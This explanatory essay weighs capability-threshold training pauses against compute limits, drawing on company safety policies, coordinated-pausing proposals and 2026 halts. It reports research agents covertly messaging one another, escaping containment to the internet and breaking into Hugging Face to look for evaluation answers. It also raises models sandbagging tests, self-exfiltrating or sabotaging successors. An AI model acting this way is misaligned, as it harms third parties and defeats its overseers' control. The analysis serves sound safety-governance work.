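# Training pauses defined by dangerous capability level

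## What a capability-based training pause is, and why compliance is known late

A training pause is a rule or agreement that stops developers from training certain AI models, either for a set time or until they meet some condition. It must specify which models it covers. An input rule forbids training that uses more than a set amount of something measurable beforehand, usually computing power. A capability rule forbids any model that can do a specified dangerous thing at a specified level, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. That level is the rule's capability threshold.

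People fear what a model can do much more than how much computation went into training it, so a capability rule targets the danger directly. But a developer finds out what a model can do by building and then testing it, so a forbidden model may already exist by the time anyone learns that it breaks the rule.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Developers first pre-train it, using tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts text well. The result can continue almost any piece of writing but follows instructions badly. Developers then post-train the model. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice settings and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This training gives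 a model most of its skill at running code, using tools and working on one problem for hours, and it can add a great deal of ability with comparatively little computing.

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It equals the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the number of seconds they run, so a developer can calculate it before training begins.

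There is no comparable calculation for a model's ability, so developers rely on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. One of these, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which the model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, to learn what the models could do. Drawing out a model's full ability is called "elicitation".

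A capability rule on training would require such tests for unreleased models too. Anthropic told reporters that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that staff already use heavily for coding.

### One invented training run under each rule

Suppose a company plans a twelve-week first run on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second. The run will use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a week, or 7.3 × 10²⁶ in total. Six weeks of reinforcement learning on a fifth of the chips will add another 10%. Suppose also that one country has an input rule that forbids any training above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while another has a capability rule that forbids any model that can exploit previously unknown flaws to break into well-defended computer systems without human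 guidance.

| Week | What happens | Input rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes its plan | The plan is over the limit, so the company must shrink it or drop it | No model exists; the company has only a forecast |
| 9 | The running total passes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | If the company went ahead anyway, its chip records now prove a breach | The half-trained model writes poor code |
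| 12 | The first run ends | Still in breach | The model fails the hacking tests |
| 13–18 | Reinforcement learning on coding and security tasks | Still in breach | In week 16 the model crosses the threshold, and nobody notices |
| 19–21 | Testers examine the finished model | Nothing new to learn | In week 21 the testers report that the model can do the forbidden thing |

Under the input rule, the company could know before training began that it would have to stop. Under the capability rule, it learned this in week 21, five weeks after the breach. During those five weeks it had not cheated, but it unknowingly held a forbidden model. Copies were on its servers, its staff may have used the model, and an intruder could have stolen it. The company could have shortened the wait by testing checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, but a checkpoint that fails the test only shows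 that the threshold is still somewhere ahead.

The input rule gives an early answer, but it can allow dangerous models and block harmless ones. If the company cut the first run to six weeks, the whole project would use about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well under the limit. With better training methods, though, the smaller model might still cross the same hacking threshold, and the input rule would not prevent it. The rule would also stop a run as large as the original even if the resulting model could do no harm. The value of compute limits depends on how closely compute tracks danger. Legislators have used compute as a proxy all the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models defined in California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, which both set thresholds in FLOP, though to impose duties on developers and not to forbid training.

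### The same delay in a real model

Something close to the right-hand column of that table happened at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On August 7, after several days of tests on an upcoming model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold because, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

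Twenty-five days passed between "we cannot rule it out" and "yes", and both answers concerned a model that already existed. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards and does not ban the model, and two days later the company released it with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A rule against reaching the capability itself would have put the company in breach on a date that nobody can now identify. Anthropic had faced a similar situation in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview. After training the model, it judged the increase in ability large enough to withhold it from general release and give it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

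### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known call for a training pause defined it by capability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The New York Times reported that more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed the letter, including Elon Musk.

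The letter did not explain how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". A rival model could beat GPT-4 at programming and lose to it at law. Laboratories could not translate the phrase into a compute limit either, because OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took. A developer halfway through a training run in spring 2023 could only have guessed whether the request covered its unfinished model. Nobody had to settle the question, because the laboratories did not pause.

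Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since given a different reason for rejecting the idea in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought that current models were worth studying and that developers needed the time.

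### How the question became live in 2026

Much of that change traces back to one incident. In May and June OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it never meant to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, which take actions with software tools, and intended to keep the agents apart and, in many cases, offline. Some of them found they could leave one another messages on a shared software package server, and on May 26 one used that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled an outage of the same server in early July did not understand what it meant and let the cybersecurity tests resume.

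Agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks then looked for the answers elsewhere. From July 10, they used credentials they had found online and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in did not improve their scores. METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on July 20, eight weeks after the first internet access.

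This incident should trouble anyone who wants a capability rule because it happened during a dangerous capability evaluation, the procedure that such a rule depends on. To find out whether a model can hack, testers must let it try with most of its safeguards off. If the model is over the limit and the test environment fails to contain it, the test that reveals the capability also causes harm.

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported who had signed by the next day, and the total soon passed 1,300. In the statement's central sentence, which SmarterX quotes in full, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated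 AI development". They asked for the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown, and they named neither a capability level nor a quantity of compute. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they turned to government because they believed competitive pressure keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone, which is the usual argument for coordinated pausing.

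Amodei's September essay made the idea more specific. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), then common standards among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with other governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The US response was lukewarm. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump also told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

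### What set off the halts

While the argument went on, two companies paused some of their training. OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company's other research and training continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. By that account, a capability finding helped cause a pause.

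The dates suggest a smaller role for the early-August finding that Astra might be Critical. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the start of the pause in late July, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced it. The finding later led OpenAI to require its strictest security for all work on the model, and in mid-August many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to meet that standard. Of the halts in 2026, this one came closest to a capability rule in operation, but OpenAI lifted it job by job as security improved, with the model's ability unchanged.

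Anthropic paused some training in August after incidents in testing, not because of a capability finding. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three outside tests, and another had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. According to the company's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, built a monitor for them, and had resumed most of this training by August 31.

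OpenAI stopped again in September. On September 20 an agent meant to work from a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences by attacking them again. Both the trigger and the condition for restarting concerned containment, so a weaker model that found the same gap would have caused the same stop.

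In the last halt of the year, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. He insisted that no incident, or credible worry of one, had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay required no measurements because the model did not exist yet. Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

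Each company chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards organisation, told Nolan that the field needs predictable pacing that others can verify, rather than ad hoc decisions. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed one possible approach on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the thresholds, which a developer may pass by showing that its safeguards are sufficient. It is less fair to the proposed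 limit relative to people, which would be a capability rule if anyone could say where the limit lay.

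## The case for forbidding a capability level

The case for a capability rule starts from the point that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how much computing power its developer used. A small model that could lead a novice through making a pathogen would endanger many people, while a model that can only summarise documents endangers nobody, however many chips it was trained on. AI companies reasoned the same way when they wrote their safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both define their thresholds without mentioning computing power. Google DeepMind traces the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". OpenAI's thresholds describe "things an AI system might be able to help someone do",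 or might do on its own.

A rule forbidding a capability level would allow a gigantic translation model, and the hypothetical company in the previous section could not avoid the rule by shrinking its training run. Dangerous small models are a realistic possibility, because post-training can add a lot of ability with little compute, and some worrying models are small to begin with. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wrote in its policy that it needs new measures for biological design tools, specialised models that usually take far less compute than a chatbot.

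A capability rule should also stay effective longer than a compute limit. Suppose a government forbids training above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each year researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given ability. After three years, a legal training run could achieve what would have taken 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the law passed, eight times the limit. Legislators could lower the limit each year, but they would first have to measure how fast methods were improving. A ban on models that can break into well-defended systems unaided would not need this adjustment.

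Even people who would rather limit inputs tend to describe their goal in terms of capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours caps on the compute used for AI research, but its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs that exceed a chosen level of ability. The group's objection to capability rules is that they may not work, and in particular that they may not stop anyone in time.

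### Coordinated pausing

Six months after the open letter of 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, worked out a capability rule in detail. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever any one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
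2. If a model fails, meaning that it succeeds at the dangerous task, its developer stops training it.
3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates it and builds protections.
5. Work resumes only when the developers have met a safety threshold.

Each new finding of a dangerous capability triggers a pause, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause regardless of what anyone found.

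The pause covers deployment and research as well as training. Developers halt current training runs and delay planned ones, including fine-tuning. They keep the model and others like it off the market, and restrict access to similar models that customers already use. A company can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, so participants would have to give up open release of frontier models. They also stop publishing related research, so that nobody else can quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett lean towards halting that research altogether but are less sure of it.

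During the pause the developer isolates the model, guards its weights, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold for restarting higher than the danger threshold for stopping, so that the model must pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

This design addresses Amodei's complaint that in 2023 nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The pause starts when testers find a dangerous ability, so researchers have a dangerous model to study. Alaga and Schuett count this among the main benefits, because safety work had until then relied largely on theory and toy models. They also expect each pause to alert the public, writing that "pausing turns would-be catastrophes into warning shots".

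Alaga and Schuett's argument about incentives is weaker. They think developers would invest more in safety to avoid triggering pauses. But a test of dangerous capability measures what a model can do, and most safety work makes a model less likely to do dangerous things without changing whether it can. Such work would help a developer end a pause sooner. To avoid a pause, the developer would have to build a less capable model or one that does badly on the test. Alaga and Schuett also worry that developers might build models that do badly on the test, and they recommend private test questions and long evaluations with people involved.

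They also foresaw that careless testing could raise the risk, because some dangerous capability evaluations resemble gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a dangerous capability evaluation.

Another worry is that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold competitors back, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. China might also catch up while American companies waited, though Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese companies to have little interest in frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party. The last reason has become less convincing. By late 2026 Amodei was citing the danger that authoritarian states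 might "build AI first" as a reason against any general pause.

### The terms they left open

Alaga and Schuett did not define the danger threshold, the test result that counts as a failure, though they call it one of the most important and hardest parts of the scheme. If it is too low, companies stop constantly and lose patience with the scheme, and if it is too high, a dangerous model passes. They also did not define the safety threshold for restarting or say which research counts as "related".

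The most important gap for coordination is the lack of a settled definition of "similar", because that word determines who else must stop. Suggested criteria include architecture, size, training data and compute. A developer knows all of these before it tests anything, so the rule for other companies would work much like an input rule. Testing every rival's model for the same ability instead would make the word unnecessary, but it would take time.

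In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release. The scheme would then have required OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to stop work on anything similar. OpenAI would have had to decide whether that included Astra, which it announced about four months later as possibly Critical. With no definition of "similar", each company would have judged its own case.

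Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that companies building advanced AI should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The sample is small, and each respondent could have had a different threshold in mind for "sufficiently". The 93% therefore agreed that some threshold exists, but not necessarily on where it is. Respondents were less supportive of letting companies inspect one another, which averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, among the lowest scores in the survey.

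### From voluntary pauses to legal ones

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who informs other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers, by publishing results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
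| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer | Other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last, as a stopgap. A contract between companies would bind them more firmly, but a company could pay the penalty and carry on, and competition authorities in the United States or Europe might treat an agreement among rivals to stop work as illegal. If each company separately hired the same auditor, the auditor could tell the others when one of them found a dangerous capability, without the companies negotiating with one another. Alaga and Schuett think this option comes closest to being both useful and achievable, though they doubt that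 companies will readily give one organisation the power to halt projects worth billions. In the long run they want a law, because only a law puts an elected government in charge of the decision, but they expect it to come slowly and under heavy lobbying.

The halts of 2026 belong in the table's first row. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped over concerns about their own models and security. The halts lacked the scheme's central feature, because no company was obliged to stop over what another had found.

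### Company thresholds with a stop attached

Companies had meanwhile written capability rules for themselves. By December 2025 twelve had published safety policies, and METR found that nine of the policies set capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI promised only to withhold models from release. The wording of the halting conditions varies a good deal.

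Anthropic's commitment to pause was the most specific, with a trigger, a way of checking for it during training and a condition for resuming. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections called the ASL-3 standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not put the security protections in place, it would compare the abilities of any model in pre-training with those of the model that had crossed this threshold. If the new model was comparable or better, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic has since dropped the commitment.

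OpenAI tied its pause to the Critical level, which it reserves for capabilities that bring "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm". At that level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt therefore ends when OpenAI decides what protections are enough, as it did with Astra.

The threshold remained in place after the Astra episode, but the rules around it are changing. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI was revising the whole Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November, which are structured arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use.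 It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Google DeepMind never explicitly promised to stop development. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, current when METR compiled its collection, describes when a model that has reached a threshold poses "an acceptable level of risk for further development or deployment". Its conditions include that protections have cut the risk to an appropriate level, and that security matches the recommended standard or is otherwise adequate in the company's judgment. METR counts the passage as a halting condition because it implies that development stops when the risk is unacceptable. Because the company kept wide discretion, it has made little commitment that it could later withdraw.

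Other companies made simpler commitments to stop, with narrower triggers. Meta will "stop development" if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company cannot reduce the risk. Microsoft will pause if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, instead promised to halt development if its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, before it had proper tests for dangerous capabilities. The halt would last until those tests were ready.

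Two sets of public rules give the company thresholds some outside support. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capability and to proceed with development only if they find the risks acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework commits it to stop at some threshold, the law therefore requires it to do so until it removes the commitment. Neither set of rules prohibits developing a specific capability.

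### Amodei's threshold proposal

In November 2026 Amodei was considering a capability rule set by law. His company had already dropped a capability rule of its own. He still opposed a general pause because of competition with authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. His essay proposes a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole.

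In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei, who considers "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" when their developers have made no "corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, contrasts this with his group's preference for caps on compute for AI research, though Amodei evidently sees more promise in blocking.

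Unlike a general pause, the proposal leaves developers below the threshold alone and lets those above it continue if their safety work has kept up. It goes further than Amodei's June plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which compared frontier models to aircraft that must pass technical tests before they can fly commercially. Under that plan, a compute threshold determined which models an outside body had to test, and the test results determined whether the government could block their deployment. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. The change fits the events of the summer, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI never intended to release.

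His speed limit is also a capability rule. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Lifland's group estimated the effect with its own forecasting model, assuming that the wait applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. In the median case, the wait would delay an AI able to do all AI research by about two months, and one able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept it up throughout.

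By the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the postponement "very substantial in a race" whose leaders are seldom more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Amodei was describing how far it set back his company and Lifland how much it benefited everyone else. If so, a lone company sacrifices a lot for a small delay, which is a reason to want a common rule. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group that made them wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), his colleague Westover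 objects that waiting for a dangerous model is like braking only at the cliff's edge.

### A model clause and its blanks

Nobody has enacted a capability rule on training. One could be short:

> No developer may continue to train, release or use in its own research any model that can do ABILITY. A model can do ABILITY if VERSION of it scores SCORE or higher on TEST. Each developer must run TEST on every new VERSION and send the result to JUDGE within seven days. A developer whose model reaches SCORE must stop at once and secure every copy of the weights, and may resume only when JUDGE confirms in writing that its safeguards are sufficient.

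The last sentence gives the clause the conditional form that Amodei favours. A drafter who wanted a flat prohibition would delete everything after "weights". The words in capitals are blanks, and the published policies show how hard each is to fill.

A drafter must first name the ability to be forbidden. The usual candidates are cyberattack, biological weapons and automated AI research, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) supplies two thresholds for automated research, with measurable indicators for each. Amodei's list in June also included loss of control, which fits such a clause badly because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The drafter must then say what the ability is measured against. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, asking how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model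 would "uniquely" enable an attack, which on a natural reading would exempt the second company to build such a model.

A drafter can choose a test that is close to the feared act, such as ExploitGym, or one that is easy to run, such as Magic's programming benchmark. Magic used its benchmark only as a signal that it was time to build better tests. Altman and Brockman propose limits at successive thresholds but do not say what the thresholds should be, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. They do suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers can track perplexity throughout pre-training, but it would reveal little about skills that a model gains afterwards.

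Few numerical thresholds for dangerous capability exist, and some measure the wrong thing. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That measures how reliably the model refuses, but a model that refuses may still know the answers. Anthropic has proposed to Congress that the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which describes a confidential draft that Politico obtained. No test reports its results in dollars or deaths, so someone would have to estimate the harm from the test results, and a company and its regulator could reach very different estimates from the same score.

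The version tested matters because the same model may seem harmless with its safety training and dangerous without it, or weak until someone gives it tools. Alaga and Schuett noted that outsiders tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do. Anthropic's old policy required new tests once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one fully tested, or had accumulated six months of improvements. Effective compute counts a more efficient method as extra computation. The clause would need some such definition of "new", or a company could test a model once and keep improving it without testing it again.

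The last question is who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they name decides, and may also accept any remaining risk. Alaga and Schuett would prefer an auditor now and a regulator later. Amodei would give the government the final say, with testing by a public agency or government-licensed private bodies. Lifland expects contested judgement calls under any arrangement because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still give the government the power, because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work against its benefits.

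## The case for limiting inputs, or for judging risk, instead

A pause defined by dangerous capabilities can't begin until somebody has tested a model, and two groups of critics would rather not wait for the test. One group would limit the inputs to AI development, which a company can count in advance. The other would judge how likely a company is to cause serious harm, considering its safeguards as well as its models' abilities. Both groups worry about the same capabilities as Alaga and Schuett, but they doubt that a pause should depend on a test result.

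### A ban on large training runs

The strictest input rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, its researchers write that ideally they would "place thresholds directly on AI capabilities". They settled for compute because they fear that by the time tests reveal a dangerous model, nobody may be able to contain it.

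How much the delay matters depends on the capability. In the invented example of the two rules, a company unknowingly held a forbidden hacking model for five weeks. If the model only answered its testers and nobody stole it, the delay did no harm. A model that could copy itself out of the company's servers, or quietly corrupt the training of its successor, could do irreversible harm in that time. The institute worries mainly about AI systems taking control from people, so it gives the delay more weight than someone worried about amateur bioweapons might.

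*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the institute's draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval, and the coalition would monitor them and could halt them. Smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could use at most 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

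These limits are very tight by the standards of frontier developers. The invented company's 100,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and its planned run was 730 times that size. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that anyone could run unmonitored, would need two years to reach the limit.

### Why the limit sits so low

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. Two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much compute. The institute did not think even the strongest models of the time were dangerous in the sense it meant, but it set the limit well below them because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Its researchers compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake at once.

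Forecasting offers little help here. Researchers can use small runs to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but they cannot easily use that result to predict dangerous abilities. Extrapolating from small runs also assumes that training techniques and data stay the same.

Training techniques are improving quickly. The institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and suspects it has fallen faster recently. It expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. After two years at the threefold rate, a training run within the limit could produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, which is more than either of those 2025 models used. The limit would then allow a model about as capable as those two, even though it looked extreme when the institute proposed it.

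To slow this erosion, Scher and colleagues would have the treaty also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Monitors of mid-sized runs would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the treaty took effect. Even then, the institute calls the arrangement a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence. Another drawback is that the research ban would require governments to police what computer scientists study, which a capability rule would not.

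A capability rule would also close a gap in the treaty, which lets people keep using any model trained before it took effect. If governments had adopted the treaty in October 2026, OpenAI's Astra would have remained legal, although the company had already judged its hacking ability Critical. The institute mainly wants to stop anyone from training a superintelligence "or an otherwise unacceptably dangerous AI". It hopes, but is not sure, that the best existing models are below this level. The 10²⁴ figure therefore stands in for a capability threshold and is set far below the point where the researchers guess the danger begins.

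### Using tests to move the limit

Another argument against capability triggers would hold even if tests gave instant results. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that testers look only for dangers they have thought of. A model could pass every test for hacking and weapons and still be dangerous in a way nobody had imagined. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for blocking training runs above a set amount of compute. The limit would stop a very large model whatever its dangers were. One co-author, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

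Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use tests, but to measure how much methods had improved, so that a panel of experts could revise the compute limit. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer matched the test scores of a 10²⁵ FLOP model using only 2.5 × 10²⁴, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level. The panel would rely on a broad range of ability tests, so nobody would have to pinpoint when a particular danger appeared. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not settle which tests to use, and they would leave a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise.

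A testing error does less damage when the panel sets an input limit than it would under a capability rule. If a test underrates a model, the panel sets the limit somewhat too high, whereas a capability rule would allow the underrated model itself. The limit would still always trail the best methods by at least one model, because somebody has to train the more efficient model before the panel can learn from it.

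Compute limits have a practical advantage over capability rules because a chip can count operations but cannot detect that the model it is training has learned to design a pathogen. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips to enforce a FLOP ceiling or stop working without a current licence, though some of this hardware is not ready to deploy.

### Capping the compute spent on research

The AI Futures Project would limit a company's research as a whole instead of the size of any single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable, including experiments, the production of training data and the training itself. The paper's illustrative company uses 64% of its compute for this work and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would leave it less than a quarter of its former research compute,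 and it could use the freed compute to serve customers or study safety.

To enforce the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Their colleague Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to delay it by only a few months.

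The cap would start working immediately, even if no one had yet found a dangerous capability. But it would restrain a company whose models were all harmless as much as one about to build a dangerous model, and it would only delay the dangerous model. Larsen and Dean call the extra year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

Their hardest problem is separating work on capability from work on safety, because much research contributes to both. In August the AI Futures Project suggested a way around this. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, so a company that disguised capability research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors.

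Companies might also hide work from the auditors. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's website, that their basic method of checking is too weak to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

### Why Anthropic gave up its automatic pause

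The other group of critics includes people who worked under a capability rule and came to dislike it. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the commitment to pause training at a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, led the rewrite and had pushed for the change for about a year. He thought the trigger was badly designed, and did not think that Anthropic's current models had become highly dangerous.

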